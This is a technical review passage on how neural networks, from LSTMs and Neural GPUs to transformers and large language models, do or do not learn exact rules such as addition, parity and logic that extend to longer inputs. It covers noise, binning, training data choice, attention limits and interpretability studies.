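On two language-recognition tasks, networks trained with noise stayed 100% accurate on strings of a million symbols after training on strings of at most 100. An LSTM began to fail at about 300,000 symbols on one task and much earlier on the other. The LSTM differed in both design and noise, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of noise. Noise may not be essential, since Chung and colleagues' tanh networks learned to remove errors after ordinary training on sequences of increasing length.

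A designer can also build the correction into the network. An early example is Das and Mozer's DOLCE, which treats the network's state as a noisy version of a discrete state and learns to recover that discrete state by grouping similar states during training.

Robinson (2020), in *Progress Extrapolating Algorithmic Learning to Arbitrary Sequence Lengths*, rounded the Neural GPU's state after training. The method, called binning, moves each number to the nearest of N evenly spaced values at every step. With three bins between −1 and 1, the values are −1, 0 and 1, and rounding removes any error smaller than 0.5. With 101 bins, it removes only errors smaller than 0.01. Robinson started with two bins and added more until rounding no longer lowered accuracy on a validation set of sequences slightly longer than the training ones, which in practice took at least three bins.

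Some networks use finely graded values and need so many bins that rounding barely helps. For these, Robinson added a "digital loss" to training, the average distance from each of the c relevant numbers $a_i$ to its nearest bin b:

$$\ell_d = \frac{1}{c}\sum_{i=1}^{c} \min_b |a_i - b|.$$

He trained on sequences of up to 20 symbols and tested on 900. For comparison, he built a network with a separate memory tape and a head that reads and writes at one place at a time.

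| Network | Copying | Random sums | Sums with long carries | Matching parentheses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural GPU | 100% | 97% | 98.5% | 97% |
| Neural GPU with binning | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Tape network | 58% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Tape network with binning | 58% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Tape network with binning and digital loss | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Binning removed all the observed addition errors without more training, so these errors probably came from drift. Binning failed on parentheses, which suggests that the remaining errors there had another cause. The digit pairs were aligned, which makes addition easier for the Neural GPU, so the addition result does not show that binning would fix the adders that Price and colleagues tested.

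### Training from disturbed starting states

Random noise may not resemble the errors a network makes on long inputs. An alternative is to start some training examples from states the network itself has produced.

Schwarzschild and colleagues (2021), in *Can You Learn an Algorithm?*, trained networks that apply the same layers repeatedly to a whole problem, such as a maze. Running the layers more times let them solve harder problems than those in training, but the gains were modest, from 9 × 9 mazes to 13 × 13. The answers got worse with too many repetitions, which Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022), in *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*, call overthinking.

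To prevent it, Bansal and colleagues ran the network for a random number of steps, then trained it to reach the solution from the resulting state after a random number of further steps. This trains the network to repair its own partial, slightly damaged solutions. The network also can't easily learn behaviour specific to, say, step 5, because it has no count of the steps already taken. In He and Wu's terms, the step number is a coordinate, and this training discourages the network from using it. Bansal and colleagues also gave the network the original problem again at every step, so that the problem was always available.

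Networks trained this way on 9 × 9 mazes reliably solved 59 × 59 mazes and solved many 201 × 201 mazes. On running parity, where each output bit is the parity of all the input bits so far, networks trained on 32-bit strings generalized to 512-bit strings.

Buitrago Ruiz and Gu (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models*, compared realistic starting states with random ones. They worked with Mamba-2 language models, whose predictions can get much worse beyond the training length of 2,048 tokens, which are words or parts of words. They propose that long texts produce internal states that the model never met in training. To test this, they trained three models for 100 more steps with different starting states:

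| Starting state | 370 million weights | 780 million | 1.3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise of fixed size | Slight improvement | No success | No success |
| Noise matched to the mean and variance of real states | Large improvement | Large improvement | No success |
| Final state from another text | Success | Success | Success |
| Final state from the previous part of the same text | Success | Success | Success |

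Success here means predictions did not get worse up to 32,000 tokens. This measures average prediction quality, which is far from exactness. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu think the matched noise failed on the largest model because it does not reflect how the numbers in a state depend on one another. In a separate test, they trained a small model to copy strings of 50 to 100 symbols and tested it on strings of 300. Carrying states over raised the share of correct symbols from 27% to 47%, so the model still could not copy the strings.

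Two papers from 2026 apply similar ideas to looped transformers, which repeat the same layers several times. *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* trained them on binary addition, with the number of loops equal to the number of digits plus a random amount from −5 to 5. The random loop counts made the models more stable, but the paper also describes a selection problem, in which only some of the computations that fit short inputs extend to longer ones. *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models* also found that random loop counts help models keep their performance over more loops. The internal states still drifted, and too wide a range of loop counts could make training collapse.

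Random starting states have a weaker record in these models. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part I* (2026) compared them with starting states computed from the input, in a language model with 730 million weights. The input-based states scored higher on six of ten benchmarks, but the random states did better on some others, including by 1.2 points on school mathematics problems. The paper did not compare them with more loops than the model had used in training, which is where random states might help most.

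### A wrong machine can be just as stable

All these methods protect whatever states the network has learned, whether or not they belong to the right rule. Papazov and colleagues' faulty addition controller, for example, matches the correct one on every short training sum but has three more states. If a network kept its states equally far apart with either controller, noise would disturb both controllers about equally often, so the disturbances would provide almost no evidence about which is correct.

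Noise might still favour the controller with fewer states if the states have to sit close together. Adding a third state midway between 0 and 1 halves the gaps, and with noise of 0.1 per step the error rate of a memory that rounds rises from 3 in 10 million to about 1 in 100. But most networks have room for many well-separated states. Twenty neurons that each sit at −1 or +1 have 2²⁰ (about a million) combinations, and any two differ by 2 in at least one neuron. A network could use five spare neurons to count to 20 columns and drop the carry at column 21, and the only added penalty from noise would be the small extra chance that one of those five neurons flips.

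Price and colleagues trained Neural GPUs with dropout and the cutoff as standard, yet nearly all of their decimal adders still failed on carries of under ten digits. Disturbing the state was therefore not enough to make the computation exact, though their test cannot tell whether the networks learned a wrong rule and applied it stably or learned the right rule and drifted from it.

Robinson's binned Neural GPU raises a similar doubt even though it made no addition errors at length 900. Rounding made its states countable, and he found that the number of different states a single cell could take grew exponentially with input length, for both addition and parentheses. The number stayed constant in the tape network. A cell has finitely many possible values, so a method that always needs more will fail at some length. Robinson could not rule out that the count levels off on inputs longer than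 he could test.

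## How does the choice of training examples affect which rule is learned?

Noise in the gradients, weights or internal state leaves the training examples unchanged, so any rule that fit them before still fits. Different examples can rule out some of those rules. But a case that almost never appears has almost no effect on the loss, so giving every input some probability of appearing is not enough to rule out every wrong rule.

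A carry travels through all 20 columns in about one of every two million random 20-bit sums. If a network got these sums badly wrong, with a loss of 5 instead of its usual loss near 0, its average loss would rise by only 0.0000024. The training set probably contains no such sum, in which case the mistake doesn't affect the training loss at all.

### Adding the rare cases

One remedy is to add rare cases to the training data. Price and colleagues tried this with the Neural GPU by adding long carries to its 20-digit training problems. The model then usually got 20-digit carries right, but not 30-digit carries.

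Small transformers gave a better result on problems of fixed size. The one-layer model in *Understanding Addition in Transformers* (2023) learned simple carries, but its loss stayed high where a carry had to pass through columns whose digits sum to 9. It reached 99% accuracy but answered 555 + 446 with 901 instead of 1001. In *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) found that the problems their early models got wrong involved long carries and the equivalent long borrows in subtraction, so they added many more of these to the training data. Of the 46 models they trained, 29 made fewer than 10 errors on a million questions. Most models trained only on subtraction made 10 or more.

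Each model worked with numbers of a single length, between 5 and 15 digits, so the longest possible carry could appear in training. The result therefore doesn't show what would happen with longer numbers. Also, a model that makes a few errors per million is still not exact.

A small change in sampling can make rare cases much more common. Suppose each column of a binary addition has a single 1 with probability 0.9 and two 1s with probability 0.05. A carry run of at least 20 columns then begins at a given place with probability $0.05 \times 0.9^{19}$, or about 1 in 150, compared with 1 in two million for random bits.

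### Easier problems first

The order of the examples can also matter. The Neural GPU could not reliably learn decimal multiplication directly, but Price and colleagues taught it using a curriculum, a training schedule that moves from easier problems to harder ones. They first trained it to multiply in a smaller base.

| Bases, in order | 128 numbers per cell | 256 | 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 only | Fails | Fails | Struggles |
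| 2, then 10 | Fails | Struggles | Struggles |
| 2, then 5, then 10 | Struggles | Works | Works |
| 2, then 4, then 10 | Works | Works | Works |

Without a curriculum, the largest network could fit the training data but did not generalise to long numbers. Using base 4 instead of base 5 as the intermediate step helped about as much as doubling the network from 128 to 256 numbers per cell. One possible reason is that a base-4 digit is two binary digits, so more of what the network has learned in base 2 carries over.

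In their experiment on multiplying three binary numbers, a network trained directly on the task could not fit even the training data. Training on two numbers and then on three gave a low training error, but every answer on longer inputs was wrong, so the network had fit the examples without learning a rule that extends to longer inputs. Varying the number of factors at random from one example to the next worked best, with a low training error and some success on longer inputs. A network that moves from two factors to three can replace a procedure specific to two factors with one specific to three, whereas mixed training favours a single procedure that works for any number of factors.

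### Logic problems sampled in two ways

A network can learn the wrong rule even when its training distribution covers every possible problem. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) showed this with simple logic problems in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*. Each problem lists some facts and rules and asks whether a statement follows. For example, "Alice is wise" does not follow from "Alice is kind", "if kind, then brave" and "if brave and calm, then wise", because nothing establishes that she is calm. The problems have 5 to 30 adjectives and up to four times as many rules as adjectives, and they need at most six steps of reasoning.

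The network was BERT, a transformer language model from 2018. Zhang and colleagues first set its weights by hand so that the first layer reads the problem and each later layer applies the rules once. This version solved every problem of up to 10 steps, so the architecture can represent the exact rule.

They then trained BERT in the ordinary way on two sets of 560,000 problems. For the first set, they chose facts and rules at random and worked out the answer ("rules first"). For the second, they randomly labelled each adjective true or false, then chose facts and rules consistent with those labels ("labels first"). Either method can produce any of the problems. The table shows accuracy by the number of reasoning steps.

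| Training problems | Test problems | 0 steps | 2 steps | 4 steps | 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules first | Rules first | 99.9% | 99.7% | 98.3% | 95.5% |
| Rules first | Labels first | 99.8% | 99.3% | 90.4% | 57.3% |
| Labels first | Labels first | 100% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.0% |
| Labels first | Rules first | 97.3% | 53.0% | 59.5% | 69.2% |
| Both | Both | 99.9% | 99.8% | 98.8% | 95.6% |
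| Both | Labels first, with more alternative proofs | 98.1% | 92.5% | 65.8% | 55.2% |

Training on both sets did not solve the problem. Slightly changing the labels-first method to increase the number of ways to prove a statement lowered accuracy on six-step problems almost to chance.

Zhang and colleagues traced part of the failure to clues such as the number of rules. An extra rule can make more statements provable but never fewer, so problems with many rules tend to have the answer "true". In the rules-first set, the answer was "true" for about 50% of problems with 38 rules and 93% of those with 80. This correlation varies with how the problems are sampled, so a network that relies on it does worse on problems sampled differently.

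To test this, they built a new training set in which the number of rules, up to 80, gave no information about the answer. Accuracy on six-step labels-first problems rose from 57.3% to 68.1%. The number of rules was therefore part of the cause, but removing this clue still left the network far from the exact rule.

Removing many clues at once quickly becomes expensive. Suppose a share p of the problems with some feature have the answer "true". To make half of them "false" without ending up with fewer problems, one has to draw about

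$$k = \frac{1}{2(1-p)}$$

times as many. Among problems with 15 facts, p is 0.908 and k is about 5. Also fixing the average length of the rules within a narrow range raises p to 0.975 and k to 20. Fixing the number of rules at 58 as well raises them to 0.991 and 56. These figures are for a single combination of values, and other combinations can be worse.

The usual training can move a network away from the exact rule even when it starts there. György and colleagues cite a 2023 result by Guy Van den Broeck, one of Zhang's co-authors, in which a transformer started with weights that solved a logic problem exactly. Further training on examples of the problem could make its solutions inexact. BERT may therefore have failed for some reason other than never reaching the right weights.

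### How long the examples have to be

Fairly short examples can be enough for a learner whose design prevents it from using many clues. He and Wu trained their controller, which uses counters without seeing their values, on inputs of up to 3, 5, 10, 20 or 40 symbols, with three seeds for each length. They tested it on inputs of 41 to 500 symbols. The table gives the share of correct output symbols for four of the six tasks. N\* is again the input length by which every situation has arisen.

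| Task | N\* | Up to 3 symbols | Up to 5 | Up to 10 | Up to 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversing a string | 2 | 51–98% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Repeating a string | 3 | 50–52% | 56–100% | 100% | 99–100% |
| Binary addition | 9 | 26–37% | 44–49% | 72–83% | 97.5–99.1% |
| Arithmetic modulo 5 | 15 | 20% | 20–21% | 67–72% | 99.8–100% |

All 72 runs on inputs of up to 20 symbols fit their training data. None of the 21 runs trained on inputs shorter than N\* generalised to long inputs, as the theory predicts. Training on inputs as long as N\* was not always enough, because the controller had spare states that could implement a wrong rule. For example, in reversal, inputs of up to three symbols include every situation, yet no run trained on them learned the rule.

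Training on strings of at most five symbols was enough to learn reversal. The counters return to zero after a fixed number of steps, which limits how far back the controller can look, but He and Wu could replace them with larger counters after training. With counters that return to zero only after 1,062,347 steps, all three controllers trained on these short strings reversed a string of a million symbols without error.

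Addition needed training examples longer than ten symbols. A ten-symbol input has to hold both numbers, so the numbers were short. Controllers trained on such inputs learned a false rule that gave the right sums in training but failed on longer numbers. When they added random 100-bit numbers, they got no complete sum right. They got 4–11% of the four lowest bits wrong and 37–49% of the bits beyond the twentieth, where guessing would get 50% wrong. Controllers trained on inputs of up to 20 symbols got 99.2–100% of the 100-bit sums right.

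Training on up to 40 symbols did not improve on this in every run, and one of the three controllers got only 70.7% of the sums right. The 100-bit numbers were also random, so long carries were rare. The test shows that longer training inputs nearly removed this false rule, but it provides little evidence about carries of 30 columns or more.

He and Wu normally added Gaussian noise to the controller's state during training. When they trained without the noise on inputs of up to 40 symbols, 14 of 15 runs across five tasks still fit the training data, and all 14 were more than 99% accurate on inputs of 500 symbols. In this system, the built-in memory and the length of the examples mattered much more than the noise.

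### When more examples slow learning

Longer examples helped, but training on more examples can slow learning. In *Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization*, Lee and No (2026) trained small transformers to fill in a table of scores for how well two five-letter strings match. A fixed rule determines each entry from its neighbours, and an answer counted as correct only if the whole table was right. With too few examples, the networks did not generalise. With enough examples to generalise, they needed the fewest training steps to reach high accuracy on new strings at an intermediate dataset size, and more steps at larger sizes. This slowdown did not appear in three-digit multiplication when the network gave the product directly.

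Part of the explanation may be that small samples contain chance patterns that help the network start learning. So and colleagues studied this with Rule 90, a cellular automaton in which each cell becomes 1 if exactly one of its two neighbours is 1. When the cells are random, knowing one neighbour doesn't help predict the result, so the network can't do better than guessing until it combines both. In a small sample, however, one neighbour will by chance predict the result slightly better than guessing, which gives the network an initial signal to learn from. Larger samples weaken these chance patterns.

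They then created such a pattern deliberately by training on rows in which 13 to 15 of the 20 cells were 1. If about 70% of cells are 1, a network that always predicts the opposite of the left neighbour is right about 70% of the time. With larger datasets, networks trained on these rows reached 98% accuracy on ordinary random rows in far fewer steps than networks trained on random rows.

Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Less Data, Faster Training*, found a similar effect but explained it differently. Their network had to learn the parity of six unknown bits out of 20. Training repeatedly on 16,384 examples took 1,500 steps, while training on all 1,048,576 possible inputs took more than 2,000. Each step used the whole dataset, so training on the smaller set took about 100 times less computation.

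The advantage remained when they removed the chance patterns linking single bits to the answer, and a small dataset with random labels gave a comparable speed-up. They argue that accidental imbalances in a small sample make the network's second layer grow faster, and that this speeds up learning in the first layer. Choosing better initial weights or learning rates for each layer largely removed the difference between small and large datasets. The explanation from So and colleagues may still hold for Rule 90, but it can't fully explain the parity result.

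Both papers measure how soon a network becomes accurate on random inputs, which is different from whether its rule is exact. Speed still matters in practice, because a network that learns too slowly may not learn the rule before training stops.

### Wrong answers in the training data

Training can tolerate many wrong answers if the errors are random. In *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, Liu and Lu (2026) trained a two-layer network to add two numbers modulo 113, which means giving the remainder when their sum is divided by 113. They replaced 80% of the training answers with random wrong ones. The network memorised many of the wrong answers, and early in training it learned them slightly faster than the right ones.

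The network had also learned the rule, but memorised errors hid it in the ordinary output. In networks that do modular addition, each neuron's weights tend to rise and fall in a regular wave as the input number increases. When Liu and Lu kept only the strongest wave in each neuron, accuracy on new problems became nearly perfect. The right answer was still the best supported one in training because it appeared 20% of the time, while each of the 112 wrong answers appeared less than 1% of the time.

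In *Understanding the Effect of Noise in LLM Training Data*, Havrilla and Iyer (2024) found similar tolerance in a language model trained on written-out additions of up to 10 digits. It learned to add perfectly even when 70% of the digits in every worked solution were corrupted, but learned nothing at 90%. One would expect learning to fail at 90% if each corrupted digit is replaced at random by one of the nine other digits. At 70%, the right digit still appears 30% of the time and each wrong one about 8%, but at 90% all ten are equally likely, so the right digit can no longer be identified from the data.

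Errors that carried over into later steps of a solution did much more harm than isolated ones. When the model saw only final answers, its accuracy fell in proportion to the share of corrupted examples. Unlike random errors, consistent errors can match a single alternative rule. For example, if every sum with a long carry had the answer that a faulty adder would give, the faulty adder would fit the data perfectly.

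### Teaching sets

A teaching set is a collection of examples chosen so that a particular learner learns exactly the right rule. György and colleagues give an example for the maximum-margin classifier, which separates "yes" from "no" examples by placing a flat boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side.

Take the rule "at least 50" for whole numbers from 0 to 100. If the learner sees that 20 is a "no" and 70 is a "yes", it puts the boundary halfway between them, at 45, and gets 46 to 49 wrong. If it sees 49 and 50 instead, it puts the boundary at 49.5 and is right about every number.

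For inputs with d coordinates, György and colleagues prove that at most 2d + 2 examples are enough for any rule of this kind on a finite set of inputs. The proof starts with the boundary the learner would draw if it saw every input. Its direction w is a weighted sum of differences between "yes" examples $x_i$ and "no" examples $x_i'$ that lie closest to it:

$$w = \sum_i \lambda_i (x_i - x_i'), \qquad \lambda_i \geq 0.$$

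A theorem of Carathéodory shows that d + 1 of these differences are enough, and each involves two examples. For comparing two 20-bit numbers, d is 40, so 41 differences are enough, and their 82 chosen examples can replace the more than half a million random ones a learner would otherwise need.

These 82 examples work only because the learner always picks the boundary with the widest margin. A multilayer network can represent an enormous number of other rules that fit the examples, and György and colleagues expect it to do very poorly with so little data. Even a linear classifier trained on a good teaching set by gradient descent, which eventually approaches the widest margin, took extremely long to become exact.

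Likewise, the 64 sums of three columns are a teaching set for an adder limited to two states, but not for one with many spare states. The more rules a learner can express, the larger its smallest teaching set, and finding that set for a powerful learner may not be feasible.

### Choosing examples with and without the rule

A designer who knows the target rule can produce the right answer to any input and work out which cases are rare. For addition, the designer can include every combination of digits and carry, sample carry runs of every length that fits, and vary the length of the numbers. The designer could also just write an adding program, so this knowledge is most useful when the rule is one part of a system that must learn other things too. György and colleagues note that in a system that also learns language, the designer controls only part of the training data.

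A designer who does not know the rule can still choose lengths sensibly. Drawing whole numbers uniformly from those below ten billion gives ten-digit numbers 90% of the time. Havrilla and Iyer instead chose the number of digits first, which significantly improved their models' performance on longer numbers. Liu and colleagues started with a small, repeated dataset and then enlarged it, which also does not require knowing the rule.

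If an expert or a slow but reliable calculation can give correct answers to new inputs, the designer can also search for inputs on which the current network fails and train on those, much as the learner in Angluin's setting receives counterexamples. The designer can find candidates by looking for inputs on which networks trained with different seeds disagree. This would have exposed the Neural GPU's errors on numbers padded with zeros, but it would have been much less useful for very long carries, where every network failed.

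## Do transformers and language models learn rules or shortcuts?

Good training examples help a network only if it can carry out the rule they illustrate. A transformer computes each symbol of its answer with a fixed number of layers, however long the sum is, and this limits the procedures it can learn.

### Layers and steps

In one pass, a transformer performs one round of computation per layer. Each round updates every position at once, so no position can use another's result from the same round. Schoolbook addition cannot finish a column without the carry from the previous one, so a 100-digit sum takes about 100 rounds. A six-layer transformer cannot follow that procedure in one pass, whatever its weights. A recurrent network can, because it performs one step for each symbol it reads.

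There are faster ways to find the carries, however. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, proved that a transformer can reproduce any finite-state machine on inputs of length T using a number of layers proportional to log T. The method combines the effects of several steps before the starting state is known.

In binary addition, two 1s in a column set the carry, two 0s clear it, and a single 1 passes it on. A block of neighbouring columns also sets, clears or passes on the carry. It has the same effect as its left half, unless the left half passes the carry on, in which case it has the same effect as its right half. In 1011 + 0111, the columns from the right are set, set, pass, pass. After one round of combining neighbours, the right-hand pair is "set" and the left-hand pair is "pass". After two rounds, the whole block is "set", so a carry leaves column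 4. Each round doubles the block size, so ten rounds are enough for 1,024 columns.

Attention allows an even shorter method for addition. The carry into a column depends only on the nearest column to its right that does not pass carries on. There is a carry if that column has two 1s and none otherwise. One attention operation that always found this column would give the right carry over any distance.

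Liu and colleagues call such methods shortcuts because they need far fewer layers than the machine takes steps. These shortcuts can be right on every input up to a given length, unlike shortcuts that are wrong on unusual inputs.

### Exact up to a given length

Parity shows why the length matters. If attention gives every bit equal weight, its output is the share of 1s, from which the network can recover k, the number of 1s. The next part of the layer then has to compute k mod 2. A network built from units like max(t, 0) computes a function made of straight segments, so it needs a number of units proportional to T to match k mod 2 for every k up to T. Beyond T, the last segment continues in a straight line and the answers are wrong.

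Many other machines have shallow shortcuts too. Krohn and Rhodes proved that any finite-state machine in a large class, called solvable, can be built from counters like this one and simple memory units. Liu and colleagues used this theorem to prove that a transformer can reproduce any solvable machine with a number of layers that depends on the machine's states but not on the input length. This is impossible for the remaining machines, such as one that tracks the order of five objects as they are rearranged, unless two classes of computational problems are the same, and researchers believe they are different.

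Training finds solutions that work on typical inputs. Liu and colleagues trained transformers of 1 to 16 layers on 19 machines, using random sequences of 100 symbols. For every machine, the best of 20 runs reached more than 99% accuracy on new sequences of the same kind. One machine tracks a walker on a line with a wall at each end. On this machine, some attention heads (separate attention operations within a layer) had learned to find the walker's most recent contact with a wall, as in a two-layer solution the researchers had worked out by hand.

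The errors on parity fit the counting method. Accuracy fell when the test strings had a different proportion of 1s from the training strings, and it was lower for numbers of 1s that were rare in training. Only about one in two billion random 100-bit strings has 80 or more 1s, so a network that learns parity by counting has no chance to learn how to handle such counts. Accuracy also dropped sharply on strings longer than those in training. Randomly shifting the position numbers during training, so that they covered every position used in the test, improved accuracy on longer strings but did not make it perfect. An LSTM made no errors in any of these tests.

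### Remembering one bit

Addition depends on the memory unit rather than the counter. *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2023) tested how reliably transformers learn to remember a single bit. The test strings are sequences of instructions, each followed by a bit. "Write" stores its bit, "ignore" leaves the memory unchanged, and the bit after "read" must match the stored one. After "write 0, ignore 1, ignore 1, read", the only correct continuation is 0. The carry in binary addition works the same way, with columns that set or clear it acting as "write" and columns that pass it on acting as "ignore".

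A two-layer transformer can represent this task exactly. The researchers trained a larger one, with six layers and 19 million weights, on strings of 256 instructions, of which about 80% were "ignore". They then tested it on sparse strings, with 98% "ignore", and dense ones, with 10%. Every test string could have appeared in training, but some were very unlikely to. The chance that a run of 50 "ignore" instructions starts at a given place is about 1 in 70,000 in the training strings and more than 1 in 3 in the sparse ones.

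The transformer appeared to learn the task perfectly on ordinary strings, but it made scattered errors on both sparse and dense ones. Its error rate varied between seeds and even within a single run. A one-layer LSTM made no errors in any of 100 runs, though it was trained on a twentieth as many examples.

The researchers trained 10,625 transformers in all to see what would reduce the errors:

| Change | Result |
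|---|---|
| Training on a mixture that includes sparse and dense strings | Far fewer errors, and none detected in 6 of 25 runs |
| More of the original data, longer training or larger networks | A much smaller improvement |
| Dropout of 50% on the input's internal representation | One of the two best changes for sparse strings, apart from new data |
| A penalty on spreading attention over many positions | The other; cut errors roughly tenfold |
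| Fixed instead of learned position information | The best change for dense strings, apart from new data |

Dropout, which adds noise to the network's internal state, reduced the errors in this experiment, but changing the examples reduced them much more. The six runs without a detected error may still not be exact, because each test had only a little over 300,000 predictions, and a network that fails once in a million predictions would usually pass.

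Part of the problem is that attention never selects one position outright. It gives each position a score, and a position's weight is the exponential of its score divided by the total for all positions. If the right position scores g higher than each of the T − 1 others, its weight is

$$\frac{1}{1 + (T-1)\,e^{-g}}.$$

With a gap of g = 8, the right position gets 97% of the attention weight when there are 100 positions but only 23% when there are 10,000. Penalising spread-out attention increases the gap, but it can also make the network concentrate its attention on the wrong position. In one trained network, attention stayed on an early "write" when it should have moved to a later one.

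### Writing sums so that a transformer can extend them

To add, a transformer also has to find the digits that belong together. Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly*, consider this the main obstacle. When they tested models trained on 10-digit sums with 11-digit ones, the models often added digits next to the right ones. Size alone had not helped earlier models, which could not add 20-digit numbers after training on 15-digit ones, even with three billion weights. Researchers got further by changing how they presented the sums:

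| Format | How the model sees 653 + 49 = 702 |
|---|---|
| Standard | 653+49=702 |
| Reversed answer, padded with zeros | 653+049=2070 |
| Index hints | a0b6c5d3+a0b0c4d9=a0b7c0d2 |
| Position coupling | 653+049=2070, with the same position number for all units digits, another for all tens digits, and so on |

Reversing the answer helps because a language model writes one symbol per pass, from left to right. In the standard format it has to write the leading digit first, and that digit may depend on a carry from the far end of the sum. In the reversed format, the model can work out each carry from the column it has just finished. If the two digits there total 8 or less, no carry leaves the column, and if they total 10 or more, one does. If they total 9, the answer digit shows whether a carry leaves, because it is 0 if a carry came in and was passed on, and 9 otherwise. The next digit therefore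 depends on only two columns and the last digit written, however long the run of carries. Each digit also gets its own pass, so the number of layers no longer limits the length of the run.

Index hints put the same letter in front of digits with the same place value, so the model can find the right digits by matching letters. *Position Coupling* (Cho, Cha and colleagues, 2024) puts this information into the position numbers instead, which avoids doubling the length of the text. In the example, the units digits 3, 9 and 2 might all have position number 8, and the tens digits 5, 4 and 0 position number 7. The starting number is random in training, so the model gets practice with all the position numbers it will need for longer sums. In He and Wu's terms, both methods turn a coordinate into a coincidence, since the model only has to check whether two labels match.

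Zhou and colleagues combined reversal, index hints and randomised position information. Their best model trained on up to 40 digits got more than 98% of random 100-digit sums right. Cho and colleagues reached 200 digits with a single-layer model trained on up to 30.

| Longest training numbers | Reach in Zhou and colleagues | Reach in Cho and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 10 digits | 10 | 70 |
| 20 digits | 25 | 135 |
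| 30 digits | 45 | 200 |
| 40 digits | 100 | 200 |

The columns are not strictly comparable. Cho and colleagues counted a length as reached if the median run got more than 95% of sums right, and 200 digits was the most their models could handle. They also chose the best version of each model by its loss on 200-digit sums, which means that long sums influenced the result.

In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, whether a model could add longer numbers than it had trained on depended heavily on chance. They trained ten models on the same data in the same order, changing only the initial weights. All ten were perfect on new sums of the training lengths, but their accuracy on longer sums varied widely. Changing only the order of the data also had a large effect. Dropout of 10% did not help significantly, and 20% did severe harm. A model with 268 million weights was no more consistent than one with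 25 million. Cho and colleagues similarly found that models with six layers did slightly worse than those with one to five, and suggest that a larger network more easily learns a shortcut that works only at the training lengths.

Zhou and colleagues found about as many errors in sums without carries as in sums with them, and concluded that carries were not a major obstacle. But their test sums were random, and long runs of carries are rare in random sums. Among 1,000 random 100-digit sums, the expected number of carry runs of seven or more columns is only 0.04. Most of Price and colleagues' decimal Neural GPUs broke down at around that length, and Zhou and colleagues' test would not have detected such a failure.

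These models cannot be exact at every length, because Zhou and colleagues used only 102 hint symbols and Cho and colleagues set a maximum position number before training. However, Cho and colleagues proved that a one-layer transformer with suitable weights can add correctly up to a length that grows exponentially with the size of its internal representation. According to Papazov and colleagues, transformers using such methods have reached two to seven times the training length, after which accuracy quickly falls.

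### Which tasks transformers can extend

Researchers have used RASP, a small programming language whose operations mirror those of a transformer, to develop a theory of which tasks transformers can generalise to longer inputs. Hattie Zhou and colleagues conjectured that transformers generalise on tasks that have a short program in a version of RASP. In 2025, Huang and colleagues proved that an idealised learner generalises on exactly the tasks that can be expressed in C-RASP, a version that can count symbols and compare the counts. For example, a C-RASP program can check whether a string has more a's than b's by counting both.

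That theorem guarantees success only in the limit, as in Gold's definition of learning. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026) proved in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* that there is no computable bound on how long the training examples must be to guarantee success for transformers with two or more layers. This holds even if the learner trains on every example up to the chosen length, fits them all perfectly and is given a limit on the size of the program.

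Their proof turns equations into programs. A string can represent three whole numbers by its counts of x's, y's and z's, and a C-RASP language can encode equations such as x · y = z. So for any system of such equations, one can write a program that accepts some string only if the system has a solution. If there is no solution, the program behaves exactly like one that rejects everything. If the training length had a computable bound, one could test the two programs on every string up to that length and conclude whether they are the same. This would be a method for deciding whether any such system has a solution, and mathematicians have known since 1970 that no such method exists.

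For transformers that store numbers with a fixed number of digits, as real ones do, Yang and colleagues found that examples of a length exponential in the size of the program are always enough, and that in the worst case a learner needs at least one that long. As with the grid controllers, these are limits on learning every program of a given size, and a particular rule such as addition may need much shorter examples. Results on a standard set of tasks are still modest. He and Wu report that the best of several improved transformers and related designs reaches 64.5% on binary addition.

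### What happens inside a language model

Large language models learn arithmetic from ordinary text, not from examples designed to teach a particular method. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) attributes their answers to a "bag of heuristics", a fairly small set of neurons that each respond to a simple pattern in the numbers or the result. One neuron, for example, mainly raised the scores of answers such as "5" and "005". No single neuron computes the sum, but together they usually give the right answer the highest score. The study looked mainly at Llama models and at problems whose answer is a single token, which the model must produce in one pass.

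In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 and found a similar division of labour. One group of internal features estimated that the sum was near 92, while another computed its last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9, and combining the two results gave 95.

*Modular Arithmetic* (2025) identifies separate groups of neurons for different digit positions, such as units and tens, across a wide range of models. It presents these groups as evidence that the models break a sum into parts and do not rely on heuristics alone.

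McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, tested whether networks represent their input as symbols in particular roles. In 4 − 7, for instance, the 4 is the number being subtracted from and the 7 is the number being subtracted. Each symbol i has a list of numbers $f_i$ and its role has another, $r_i$. Multiplying every entry of one by every entry of the other gives a table, written $f_i \otimes r_i$, and the network's representation should then be close to

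$$W\Big(\sum_i f_i \otimes r_i\Big) + b,$$

where W and b are the same for every input. The role matters because simply adding the lists for 4 and 7 would give the same result for 4 − 7 and 7 − 4. They fitted this formula to seven language models and examined one, GPT-OSS-20b, in detail on arithmetic, logic, code and language. When they replaced its own representations with those from the formula, its behaviour stayed largely the same. Editing a symbol's role also changed the output as predicted.

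This is good evidence that the model uses symbolic structure, but a model can represent the digits and their places correctly and still add them wrongly. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) reports that in a small Llama model with extra training on arithmetic, the last digit of each number was easy to read from the internal state, but the last digit of the sum was almost absent. Improving the model's internal representation of the numbers did not stop accuracy from collapsing on sums with more digits.

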